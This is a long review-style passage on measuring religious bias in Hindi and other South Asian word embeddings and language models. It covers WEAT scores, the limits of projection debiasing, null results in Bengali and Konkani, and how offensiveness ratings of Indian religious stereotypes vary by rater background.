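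The test is cruder than its score suggests, because the Hindu side has only two names, *hindu* and *hindutva*, and the second refers to a political ideology, Hindu nationalism. The campaign for a temple at Ayodhya was central to that movement, so *mandir* (temple) would lie near *hindutva* in political news even if the corpus contained nothing about worship.

Effect sizes divide a difference by the spread, so they don't show how large the difference is. *BhashaKritika* reports that in generated Hindi text, how-to articles had a higher religious bias score than textbook passages (1.73 against 1.30) but a smaller undivided difference (0.91 against 1.01). The effect sizes for religion in Hindi embeddings therefore can't show that the prejudice about surnames (1.55) is nearly as strong as the knowledge about mosques and temples (1.75). Malik and colleagues make this kind of comparison for gender,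 arguing that bias scores close to the meaningful-encoding scores show how much bias the embedding contains.

### Does the result hold up in other models?

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the Hindi religion tests on DistilmBERT, a compressed version of BERT that covers 104 languages. The scores were 0.965 for religious terms (p = 0.020) and 1.414 for surnames (p = 0.001). They also report strong religious bias in Hindi FastText vectors. In GloVe, ELMo and DistilmBERT, the Hindi adjectives gave a higher score for surnames than for religious terms. The three models were trained by different methods, and only GloVe and ELMo share a corpus, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one embedding. It could still come from the word lists, which were the same for all three.

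In April 2023 Mukherjee and Raj released code to repeat the original calculations. According to the *soc_bias* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, they could rerun the translated tests only for gender because they lacked the English lists for the others. They could not check the religion scores of 1.05 and 0.93, which the comparison between translated and Hindi adjectives depends on. They also marked results that differed significantly from the published ones, so the direction of the bias is better established than its exact size.

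### Removing a religion direction

If an embedding contains a direction that separates Hindus from Muslims, one can try to delete it. Malik and colleagues used linear projection. First they find a vector v of length 1 that points along the supposed difference between the religions. Then they change every word's vector w as follows:

w′ = w − (w · v) v

The product w · v measures how far the word vector w extends along the religion direction v. Subtracting that much of v from w removes the religion component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

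Finding v is the hard part. The simplest way is to subtract one name's vector from another's, and Malik and colleagues tried *Acharya* minus *Nasir*. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to a list of religious terms and to a list of Hindu and Muslim surnames.

A direction taken from surnames may also carry legitimate knowledge, such as the link between mosques and Islam. To protect this, they took a second direction from religious terms and removed it from the surname direction before using it:

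d′ = d(surnames) − (d(surnames) · d(terms)) d(terms)

The corrected direction d′ is at right angles (orthogonal) to the direction of religious terms, so deleting d′ should leave what lies along the latter untouched. The results for single words in GloVe were these:

| Direction removed | Bias, religious terms | Bias, surnames | Religious knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
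| Acharya minus Nasir | 1.28 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| Main direction of religious terms | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Main direction of surnames | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Surname direction, made orthogonal to religious terms | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.59 |

Removing the difference between the single pair of surnames Acharya and Nasir erased some knowledge but left the religious bias unchanged, probably because the two names differ in much more than religion. *Acharya* is also a title for a religious teacher, while Nasir is a common first name, so the difference between them is partly that between a title and a name. A single pair can work for gender. Removing the difference between the Hindi words *naari* (woman) and *nar* (man) lowered the bias linking mathematics to men from 1.12 to 0.44. Those words differ in little besides gender, whereas no pair of surnames differs only in religion.

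The surname direction did much better, presumably because the quirks of individual names partly cancel out over a list. It more than halved the surname bias but lowered the bias for religious terms by less than a third, so a good part of the association between religion and praise lies outside the direction that separates surnames.

Making the direction orthogonal to religious terms helped very little, raising the knowledge score from 1.54 to 1.59. As the third row of the table shows, deleting the main direction of the religious terms barely changed the knowledge score. That direction probably has little to do with the difference between Hinduism and Islam, so protecting it preserves little knowledge. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most in a list, which could as easily be the difference between objects and people.

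### Bias that projection can hide

A low score after projection may also mean that the test no longer detects bias that is still there. Suppose five words have the three-entry vectors below. Khan and Sharma differ only in the first entry, so removing the direction of their difference sets every word's first entry to 0.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with *hinsak* before | Cosine with *hinsak* after |
|---|---|---|---|
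| hinsak (violent) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Khan | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sharma | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| madrasa (Islamic school) | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| mandir (temple) | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A test with these two surnames now finds no bias, since "violent" is equally close to both. But "violent" is still closer to "madrasa" (an Islamic school) than to "temple", so a program that used these vectors could keep treating a mention of a madrasa as a sign of violence.

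In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this happens with gender in English. They examined two well-known debiasing methods. One deletes the gender direction from trained word vectors, and the other trains GloVe to concentrate gender in a single entry of each vector, which users can drop. Both methods greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9 per cent of the time before the gender direction was deleted and 92.5 per cent afterwards. With the GloVe method, they matched 85.6 per cent of the time. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict the original leanings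 of 4,000 others. It was right for 89 per cent of them after the gender direction was deleted and for 97 per cent with the GloVe method.

Projection changes how words relate to the gender direction but leaves most of their relations to each other unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg consider these remaining associations the more dangerous kind of bias, because a program that sorts job applications is more likely to rely on such words than on pronouns.

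Malik and colleagues used the same kind of projection but did not run the clustering or classifier tests, so nobody knows how much religious bias their method hid rather than removed. There is reason to expect that it hid a good deal, because Gonen and Goldberg found hidden bias even in embeddings where the visible bias was almost gone, and nearly half of the visible bias remained in the Hindi embeddings.

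### Generated text and an attempt to rewrite it

*BhashaKritika* uses word embeddings to measure bias in the text they are trained on. Researchers at Krutrim, an Indian AI company, had language models write 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text in ten Indian languages. They then trained FastText on samples of a million Hindi texts in each of seven styles and ran a WEAT for religion. Their lists contain ten terms for Islam, such as *masjid*, *hijab* and *madrasa*, ten for Hinduism, such as *mandir*, *puja* and *ashram*, and ten adjectives each of praise and contempt. In every style, the Islamic terms were more closely associated with contempt, relative to praise, than the Hindu terms were. The effect size ranged from 0.67 in texts written from the viewpoint of an invented person to 1.73 in how-to articles. Texts machine-translated from English scored 0.71, among the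 lowest.

These lists are independent of those of Malik and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is useful evidence. One flaw is that the words of praise include "spiritual", "religious", "devout" and "sacred" (listed twice), which describe religious life more than they praise anyone. The Hindi words chosen for them also come from Sanskrit, the language of Hindu scripture. In one set of textbook passages, for which the scores of all the adjectives are available, these five entries account for 0.47 of a total difference of 1.11, or about 43 per cent. Much of the rest comes from words such as "extremist" and "fundamentalist", which fit the idea of prejudice better.

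The models had based many of their texts on web pages, so the researchers could compare the two. Religious bias was 1.43 in the original pages and 1.14 in the textbook passages made from them. The score linking "extremist" to Islam fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and the one for "terrorist" fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The models may have toned down hostile passages. Turning news and forum posts into textbook prose may also have lowered the scores by itself, since textbooks contain fewer reports of attacks.

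The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. For each religious term, they replaced about 20 textbook passages that matched the stereotype with generated passages that reversed it, linking Islam with good qualities and Hinduism with bad ones. After retraining, the effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. This drop is very small, although they call the strategy scalable. The three unaltered Hindi textbook samples scored 1.14, 1.30 and 1.34, so the difference between samples can be four times as large as the effect of replacing passages. The researchers say they ran no significance tests.

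In the scores for individual adjectives, about three quarters of the drop in the WEAT score came from words of praise, as "respected", "devout" and "kind" moved away from Hinduism. The words of contempt together moved only slightly away from Islam, and "fanatical" moved closer to it (from 0.034 to 0.040). A WEAT score falls whether texts disparage Hindus or praise Muslims.

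## Does the same bias appear in other languages and corpora?

Researchers who looked for the Hindi pattern in other South Asian languages mostly found no significant religious bias, and in Bengali they found a bias in the opposite direction. Most of the tests could only have detected a strong bias, so embeddings with no significant result may still contain a weaker bias against Hindus or Muslims. Many studies of non-Western embeddings also left religion out.

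### Seven languages and one model

Mukherjee and colleagues modelled a set of tests for religion, caste, occupation and gender on the Hindi ones of Malik and colleagues. They ran them in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Telugu and English, using FastText and the multilingual model DistilmBERT. DistilmBERT gave these results for religion:

| Language | Religious terms | Surnames |
|---|---|---|
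| Hindi | 0.965 (p = 0.020) | 1.414 (p = 0.001) |
| Bengali | −1.179 (p = 0.996) | no significant result |
| Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Telugu, English | no significant result | no significant result |

The Bengali result has p above 0.95, so it counts as significant in the reverse direction. If the Bengali lists are in the same order as the Hindi ones, words of praise were more closely associated with Muslim terms, and words of contempt with Hindu terms. FastText gave no significant result for most of the biases in the six languages other than Hindi.

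One reversed result out of twelve tests (two religion tests in each of six languages) is weak evidence. If there were no bias in any of the tests and they were independent, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹²) that at least one would give a p-value as extreme as 0.996 in either direction.

The other significant results give further reason to doubt the Bengali one. Outside Hindi, DistilmBERT produced five significant results across all the types of bias, and four ran against the stereotype: the Bengali result, caste in Punjabi (−1.216), caste in Urdu (−1.107) and gender in Urdu (−1.221). The Urdu gender result would mean that Urdu text links men with stereotypically female adjectives and women with stereotypically male ones. Few readers of Urdu would recognise this pattern, and if it is noise, the Bengali result may be noise too.

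### Could a Muslim majority explain the Bengali result?

About seven in ten Bengali speakers are Muslim, so Bengali text may describe Muslims more favorably than Hindi text does. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, Urdu should show a similar reversal because its speakers are mostly Muslim, and the religion tests in Urdu gave no significant results.

A Thai example shows how easily researchers can find a cultural explanation after the fact. A BERT model trained only on Thai placed insects closer to pleasant words than flowers were (−0.629, p = 0.996), while DistilmBERT gave the usual result (1.062). Mukherjee and colleagues searched the web, read that Thais eat certain insects as delicacies, and favoured the Thai model's result. But their Thai annotator regarded eating insects as a common activity and did not explicitly connect it with liking or disliking them. A taste for insects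 also would not explain why flowers should be less pleasant.

Tests of chat models in Bengali found a bias in the opposite direction from the embedding result. In *Social Bias in Large Language Models For Bangla*, Sadhu, Saha and Shahriyar (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sentences that attributed a trait to unnamed people. The models had to choose whether the people were Hindu or Muslim. For positive traits, all four leaned towards "Hindu". For negative traits related to ideology, GPT-4o leaned clearly towards "Muslim". The bias scores were smaller when the models filled a blank in sentences adapted from real text. These models are now old, and their choices also reflect later training, so the experiment doesn't refute the embedding result, but it does make it less likely that Bengali text in general favours Muslims.

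Other studies of Bengali embeddings can't answer this question because they don't test for religious bias. An earlier study of static and contextual Bengali embeddings, cited by Sadhu and colleagues, tested only gender. *Evaluating Bias in Low Resource MLMs* (2026) examines gender and professions in a Bengali BERT model.

### Small corpora, weak models and unsuitable lists

A test can miss a bias if the embedding was trained on too little text. In *AraWEAT*, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020) trained Arabic embeddings on news from eight years between 2007 and 2017, and tested whether mathematics lay closer to male words and the arts to female ones. They found no significant effect in any year when they used 300,000 sentences per year, but with a million they found significant effects of between 0.92 and 0.97 in 2009, 2015 and 2017. The embeddings trained on the smaller corpora also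 did worse on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The results also depend on the model. In Turkish, DistilmBERT showed no significant association between flowers and pleasant words (0.084, p = 0.380), but a BERT model trained only on Turkish did (0.692, p = 0.003). Mukherjee and colleagues found that on standard tests such as flowers and insects, DistilmBERT gave smaller effects than other models in Urdu but usually larger ones in Telugu. The lack of a significant religion result is therefore more informative for Telugu than for Urdu, where a better model might have shown an effect.

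Lists designed for Hindi may also suit other languages badly. Agrawal, Bansal and Mittal are surnames from north Indian trading communities, while Bengali Hindus more typically have surnames like Ghosh or Banerjee. If the tests kept the Hindi surnames, the Bengali and Telugu versions compared names that are rare in those languages. In Punjabi, a comparison of Hindus with Muslims leaves out Sikhs, who are the majority in the Indian state of Punjab.

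Poor word lists, small corpora and weak models would all push the scores towards zero or make them erratic. Real social differences could do the same, and the published scores aren't enough to separate these causes. A meaningful-encoding test in each language would help. For example, a low score for associating Muslims with contempt is some evidence that a Telugu model lacks that prejudice, but only if the model also links the Telugu word for "mosque" with Islam.

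### How large a bias would go unnoticed?

A result can be non-significant because the evidence is weak, and with short word lists the evidence is weak unless the bias is very strong. With seven adjectives of praise and seven of contempt, an effect has to reach roughly 0.9 before p falls below 0.05, assuming the adjectives' scores are normally distributed. The surname effect of 0.71 that remained in the debiased Hindi vectors had a p of 0.10, so even that would count as a null result. A bias in Marathi or Telugu half as large as the Hindi surname bias of 1.55 would probably have gone unnoticed.

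A researcher can show that an embedding has little bias only if the range of plausible values for the effect stays close to zero. A range from −0.6 to 1.0, for example, is compatible with both no bias and strong bias. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report ranges of plausible values. They conclude that the stereotypes found in Hindi "are not equally reflected in other Indian languages", but they also call WEAT an inconsistent measure because so few of their results were significant. This undermines their conclusion about Hindi, since an inconsistent measure can't establish that two languages differ.

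Non-significant test results also cannot prove that a debiasing method has reduced bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) makes this criticism of an earlier method, whose evaluation relied mainly on sentence tests with non-significant results.

### Low scores in Konkani

A model that barely understands a language can look unbiased in it. In *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) checked for this in Konkani, the official language of the Indian state of Goa. They wrote 313 pairs of sentences in English and Konkani about Goan groups. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other differs only in the group it names. They measured how often each of five BERT-type models gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. A model with no preference would do so about half the time.

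In English, the models gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in 50.2 to 62.3 per cent of pairs. In Konkani, all five models were close to 50 per cent. To find out why, Barbosa and colleagues also compared each stereotypical sentence with a meaningless one. A model that handles Konkani well should nearly always give the meaningful sentence the higher probability.

| Model | Stereotype preferred in Konkani, all pairs | Stereotype preferred in Konkani, religion pairs | Meaningful sentence preferred in Konkani |
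|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 50.5% | 5 of 12 | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 53.4% | 6 of 12 | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 50.2% | 9 of 12 | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 49.5% | 4 of 12 | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 49.2% | 9 of 12 | 91.4% |

The first two models couldn't tell sense from nonsense, so their bias scores in Konkani are meaningless. The other three did much better. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that these Indian models can process Konkani but encode little about Goan society. Results in English support this conclusion, since MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 showed more bias about groups known all over India, such as Hindus and Muslims, than about groups known only in Goa.

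But an average near 50 per cent can also hide opposite preferences. In Konkani, IndicBERT-v2 preferred the stereotype in 65.5 per cent of pairs about occupations but only 33.3 per cent of pairs about language communities. Both results were significant, and they largely cancelled out in the average.

On religion, MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2, the only two models officially trained on Konkani text, each preferred the stereotype in nine of the twelve Konkani pairs. A model with no preference would reach nine or more about 7 per cent of the time, so these scores cannot show whether either model is biased. In English, MuRIL preferred the stereotype in eleven of the twelve pairs, the only significant result for religion in either language.

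Poor tokenisation, the splitting of words into pieces that a model can process, may also contribute to the low scores, but it can't fully explain them. IndicBERT-v1 drops vowel signs from Konkani words, and the name of the fishing community, *Nustekar*, loses three of its five syllables. MuRIL splits the names of Goan groups into an average of 1.9 pieces in English and only slightly more, 2.2, in Konkani, yet its overall bias score falls from 62.3 to 50.2 per cent.

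### Where researchers left religion out

The Arabic study did not test religion. Lauscher and colleagues translated the English tests that use ordinary words and dropped those that use personal names, because names are hard to translate. This was reasonable for tests of African American names, but it also removed the kind of test easiest to adapt for comparing Muslims and Christians in Arabic.

Senthil Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Casteism in India, But not Racism*, examined gender and caste in Hindi and Tamil and left religion out, although their introduction names it as a possible bias. They compared pleasant and unpleasant words with names for upper and lower castes:

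| Embedding | Pleasant and unpleasant words, by caste | High-paid and low-paid jobs, by caste |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi Word2Vec | 1.08 | −0.38 |
| Hindi FastText | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Tamil FastText | 1.84 | 1.55 |

A positive score means that pleasant words, or well-paid jobs, are associated with upper castes. The two Hindi embeddings, trained on different corpora by different methods, give job scores with opposite signs. Religion also affects the caste test indirectly, because in both languages the "pleasant" words most closely associated with upper castes include "Vedic", which refers to Hindu scripture. Some of the "unpleasant" words, such as "oppressed", describe what lower castes have suffered, so text that condemns caste discrimination would also raise the score.

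The same study mistakes a null result for proof of fairness. To test for racism, Senthil Kumar and colleagues compared pleasant and unpleasant Hindi words with a list of terms used against people from India's north-east. The list mixes slurs with the ordinary words for "Chinese" and "Nepali". They concluded that the embeddings were "racial-free" because the score was −0.36 in a single embedding, with no p-value. A small negative score from a few words, some of them neutral, cannot support that conclusion.

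Some researchers have studied religion outside South Asia, but not with embedding association tests. *IndoNLG* (2021), which presents language models for Indonesian, examined the words a model produced about each religion. These were mostly ordinary knowledge, such as "Jesus Christ" for Christianity, though the model also linked Confucianism with the word for ethnic Chinese. In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) used sentence probabilities to compare bias, including religious bias, in English, Greek and Persian models. They found that such methods depend heavily on the language, and suggested that the Greek and Persian models showed more bias because they were trained on text written by ordinary internet users. Lauscher and colleagues found no such pattern in Arabic, where embeddings trained on Twitter were on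 average no more biased than those trained on Wikipedia. But their tests didn't cover religion, and religious prejudice may be more common on Twitter than in an encyclopedia even if gender prejudice is not.

More recent work has not filled the gap. The association tests in *BhashaKritika* cover only Hindi.

### Older evidence from English

With DistilmBERT, the tests modelled on Hindi gave no significant result for religion in some languages, including English. But researchers had already found religious bias in English embeddings by other methods.

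*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended a debiasing method designed for two genders to categories with more than two groups, such as race and religion. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) compared several such methods on religious bias in three embeddings.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, tested how word embeddings affect programs trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the programs over 1.1 million sentence pairs, such as "The dishonest person swapped a cap" and "The Muslim person swapped a cap". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, but the program built on GloVe gave a probability of 0.97 that the first implied the second. Overall, it gave the correct answer, "neither", for 76.5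 per cent of the pairs, and the program built on ELMo did so for 65.1 per cent. Removing two religion directions from GloVe raised its figure to 89.4 per cent. Dev and colleagues report that their method for contextual embeddings, which reduced gender bias, was ineffective or inapplicable for religion.

These percentages don't show which religion fared worst, because they combine words for 17 kinds of believer with both favourable and unfavourable adjectives. The Muslim example is one of the most extreme in the set, and some errors may come from the program itself. Even so, removing the religion directions improved the results, which suggests that the vectors caused part of the problem. The later null result in English came from a different model, different words and a different kind of test, so it is no reason to think that English embeddings are free of religious bias.

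## When does an association with a religion count as harmful?

An association with a religion is harmful when it demeans the people who belong to that religion or puts them at a disadvantage. An effect size can't show either, so people have to judge, and their judgements vary with their country, religion and place in society.

### Knowledge, generalisations, insults and consequences

Bias tests often mix religious knowledge, such as the link between mosques and Islam, with prejudice, which calls for a different response. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, had to separate the two when they built a test of Indian stereotypes. Annotators from different communities wrote down the stereotypes they knew. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, for example that Sikhs wear turbans, and kept those with consequences for society.

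The link between Jains and vegetarian food is a mild generalisation. Nawale and colleagues call such links cultural stereotypes and still consider them a fairness problem, because they reduce a community to a single trait. But not knowing about such a link can also cause offence. Nawale and colleagues count suggesting a meat dish to a community widely known to be vegetarian as misrepresentation. Because Jains usually avoid meat, a recipe assistant should not suggest it to them by default, but it should give a chicken recipe to a Jain who asks for one.

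Linking Muslims to terrorism is an accusation, and Nawale and colleagues class it as an offensive stereotype, along with the claim that Christians convert people by force. An experiment on gender suggests that the link can hurt Muslims even if it changes nobody's mind. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed randomly chosen participants image-search errors that reinforced a gender stereotype, violated one or were neutral. Participants experienced the reinforcing errors as more harmful, women more so than men, but their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour hardly changed. If religious stereotypes work the same way, researchers who measure only changes in belief would miss most of the harm.

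Some associations are harmful only because of how people use them, and a list of offensive words would not catch them because they contain no insult. Suppose a letting website predicts which applicants will cook meat, and a landlord who wants vegetarian tenants relies on the prediction. The program has correctly learned that people called Khan usually eat meat and people called Jain usually don't. The landlord still ends up refusing Muslims, including those who are vegetarian.

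The website is invented, but the signs it would use to infer religion are real. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. The paper lists names, neighbourhoods and spending on pork or beef among the signs from which a system could infer religion. Many interviewees also worried about safety apps, which map dangerous places from users' reports. They said the mostly middle-class users tended to mark Muslim, Dalit and slum areas as unsafe, which could lead the police to patrol those areas more heavily. The study reports these experts' accounts but did not measure the effect on policing.

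Few researchers measure allocational harm, such as housing discrimination. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. By comparison, 50 gave stereotyping as a reason and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. One likely reason is that the data for stereotyping are easier to get. A stereotype test needs only a word list and a model, while a test for housing discrimination needs records of who applied for each flat and who got it.

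### How common a stereotype is, and how much it hurts

Six annotators judged Indian stereotypes for Bhatt and colleagues. Five recognised each of the links between Jains and vegetarian food and between Muslims and butchers as widely held. Three recognised each of the links between Muslims and terrorists and between Buddhists and kindness. These counts measure how widely a stereotype is recognised, so an accusation of terrorism can score lower than a remark about diet and the same as a compliment.

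Stereotypes rank differently by offensiveness than by how many annotators recognise them. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities and about the peoples of Indian and US states. Language models proposed the stereotypes, and people checked them. Raters judged how offensive each word would be as a generalisation about a group, from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Terrorist" scored 4 and "kind" scored −1, although equally many of Bhatt and colleagues' annotators recognised the stereotypes that use these words.

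A stereotype can also be familiar in one country but unknown to most people who live around its targets in another. Jha and colleagues asked three raters living in South Asia and three raters of South Asian identity living in North America whether people commonly believe that Indians smell bad. All three raters in North America said yes, and none in South Asia did. The stereotype scored 2.6 for offensiveness. A survey conducted only in India would have missed this insult, which Indians abroad know well.

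Knowing a stereotype also does not mean believing it. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes that students across India submitted in a survey. Muslim participants submitted "terrorist" as a stereotype of Muslims. People are often the most familiar with insults aimed at them, so a high count for a stereotype may partly reflect how often its targets have heard it.

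Another measure is how often two words appear together in text. In Wikipedia, Dev and colleagues found 979 sentences containing both "Christian" and "poor", 646 containing "Muslim" and "terrorist", and 51 containing "Jain" and "vegetarian". The first total includes sentences about Christian charities that feed the poor, although these don't describe Christians as poor. The total for Jains is low although the stereotype is well known, presumably because Wikipedia mentions Jains less often.

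Prevalence still matters, because a landlord can act on a stereotype only if he knows it, and a well-known insult probably hurts more than an obscure one. But a developer who corrected the most prevalent stereotypes first would get to stereotypes about Jain cooking before stereotypes about terrorism.

### Offensiveness scores for India's religions

Dev and colleagues used the SeeGULL ratings to estimate how offensive the SPICE stereotypes are. They looked up the rating of each attribute word, which is the trait or job that a participant attached to a group, and averaged the ratings for each group:

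| Group | Average offensiveness (−1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Brahmins | −0.74 |
| Hindus | −0.50 |
| Christians | 0.33 |
| Sikhs | 0.67 |
| Dalits and Scheduled Castes | 2.33 |
| Muslims | 2.71 |

Stereotypes of Muslims are 3.21 points more offensive than those of Hindus, on a scale that spans five points. Caste matters almost as much as religion. Stereotypes of Brahmins are milder than those of Hindus in general, and those of Dalits are nearly as offensive as those of Muslims.

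Raters judged these words in sentences of the form "Most Australians are …" or "Most Mexicans are …", not as descriptions of Indian religious communities. Each word therefore has the same score for every community, although its meaning can depend on whom it describes. "Butcher" names an ordinary trade when it describes Australians, but in India it can mark someone as a target, because mobs there have killed people whom they suspected of slaughtering cows or eating beef. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an IndiaSpend article whose headline gives the Muslim share of those killed since 2010 as 84 per cent.

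The scores also cover only 217 of the about 1,400 attribute words in SPICE, or roughly 16 per cent. Jha and colleagues rated the 1,800 words that occurred most often in their own stereotypes, which concern nationalities and states. Many Indian insults are therefore missing, including *kaalu*, a derogatory word for a dark-skinned person. Dev and colleagues conclude that the real differences between communities are much wider than those in the scores. That is plausible for Dalits, since "untouchable" is among the unrated insults they discuss, but the missing words could move the averages for Sikhs and Christians in either direction.

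An average can also hide a serious insult. A community described with the word "terrorist" (4) and five harmless words (−1 each) would average −0.17. The score of −0.5 therefore doesn't rule out demeaning stereotypes of Hindus. The scale also counts "unsure" as 0, so a rater who doesn't understand a word makes it look nearly inoffensive.

The main text of the SeeGULL paper places the raters in North America, but its appendix places them in India and gives an Indian rate of pay, so it is unclear who they were. If the main text is right, the scores for Indian communities reflect what English speakers in North America find insulting. Only three people rated each word, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. For "uncivilized" they gave −1, 4 and 3, which average to 2.

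The two papers also disagree about "poor", one of the SPICE stereotypes of Christians. Jha and colleagues report a score of 2.3, while Dev and colleagues report 3.33 from the same ratings. Dev and colleagues don't state how many rated words each community's average includes. If the Christian average includes only three, this discrepancy alone would change it by about a third of a point, which is the whole difference between the Christian and Sikh averages. That difference is too small to interpret. The difference between the Hindu and Muslim averages is nearly ten times as large, so errors of this size couldn't remove it.

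### Hindus and Christians in four countries

In India, SPICE participants described the Hindu majority as "devotional", "vegetarian" and "casteist". "Casteist" is a criticism of how a dominant group treats others, but it is unfair to many individuals and absurd when applied to a Dalit Hindu.

*BD-SHS* (2022), a hate-speech dataset of Bengali comments from Bangladesh, where Hindus are a minority, files racial insults under religion in its annotation rules. Its makers found few comments about race and judged that most of these demeaned non-Muslim ethnic groups. This indicates that online abuse in Bangladesh often targets ethnic and religious minorities as one group, though it doesn't measure contempt for Hindus in particular.

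In Pakistan, where the census counts Scheduled Castes separately from other Hindus, an insult to a Hindu can refer to caste, religion or both. In the United States, Hindus are a small minority, mostly of Indian descent, and abuse may be aimed at them as Indians. The stereotype about smell is an example, although SeeGULL groups people by nationality and so doesn't distinguish Hindus from other Indians. The sentence "Hindus don't belong here" would puzzle a reader in Delhi but would be a threat in Karachi or Dhaka.

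Christians are the majority in the United States but a small minority in India, where SPICE participants described them as "poor" and "lower caste". An American rater would probably think "lower caste" was a mistake, since American Christians have no caste. In India it is an insult that refers to a real disadvantage. Many Indian Christians descend from Dalit converts, but the 1950 government order listing the Scheduled Castes excluded Christians, so Dalit Christians didn't qualify for the places reserved for those castes.

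All six of Bhatt and colleagues' annotators recognised "missionary" as a stereotype of Christians. Many American Christians would regard being a missionary as a respectable calling, but in India the label is close to the accusation of forced conversion.

Language models trained on English text sometimes reproduce the Indian stereotype. Dev and colleagues tested four models on the kind of sentence pairs described earlier, in which neither sentence implies the other. All four treated "Christian" and "poor", and "Christian" and "lower caste", as if one followed from the other. Across all the religious stereotypes tested, XLNet made this mistake in 29 per cent of pairs and ELECTRA in 28.4 per cent. When Jha and colleagues paired nationalities with random attributes, the same two models made it in only about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the groups and words differ, but random error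 alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Neither dataset shows how Christians are stereotyped in Pakistan and Bangladesh, where they are small minorities. SPICE covers only India, and SeeGULL doesn't sort people by religion. Assuming that the Indian stereotype applies unchanged in those countries would be a guess.

Even researchers who know the local setting must decide whose bad scores to report. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiment with a standard sentiment classifier, both "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered a sentence's rating. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the same results, presents the result for "Muslim" as bias against a marginalised group and doesn't mention the one for "Hindu". Leaving it out makes sense if the classifier is used only in India, but people can also run it on comments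 from Pakistan or the United States, where Hindus are a minority.

### How raters' backgrounds change what they find offensive

Raters in different regions hold different values. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) recruited 4,309 people in eight regions, 444 of them in India, and had each rate 40 texts from 0 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive). *D3CODE* (2024) divided raters into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The raters who endorsed all the values most strongly came mostly from the Indian, sub-Saharan African and Arab regions, while those who endorsed them least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural region. This difference in values makes an Indian and a German less likely to agree on how offensive an insult to a religion is, though the clusters alone don't show how either would rate it.

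Differences in historical knowledge also cause disagreement. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), people from different cultures labelled the same memes as hateful or not and commented on their choices. Recurring themes in their disagreements included the history of conflict between Hindus and Muslims and sensitivity around minorities. One person commented that a meme could look like mockery of an immigrant in the American context. The dataset lists 22 items on Islam and none on Hinduism, so it can't show whether Indians and Americans also disagree about insults to Hindus.

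People outside a community may mistake a defence of a minority for an attack. *Suum Cuique* (2022) includes an angry, obscene comment telling someone who denies discrimination in India to stop killing people for eating beef. Three classifiers scored its offensiveness at 0.95 to 0.99, but both South Asian annotators considered it acceptable. A website that relied on the classifiers would delete a protest against violence towards a minority. The comment was chosen because the annotators and classifiers disagreed about it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

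There is much less evidence about the raters' own religion, and the closest parallel comes from research on race in the United States. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites Roussos and Dovidio's finding that people with stronger prejudice against Black people were less likely to see anti-Black hate speech as a hate crime and more likely to defend it as free speech. If religious prejudice works similarly, raters who share a contempt for a minority would be the least able to recognise it.

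In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), American adults first rated eight social groups on traits such as friendliness, then judged whether posts attacked the dignity of those groups. This lets researchers compare each person's prejudices with that person's labels. A South Asian version of the study could ask Hindu, Muslim and Christian raters about one another before showing them any posts.

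### What a majority vote does to a minority

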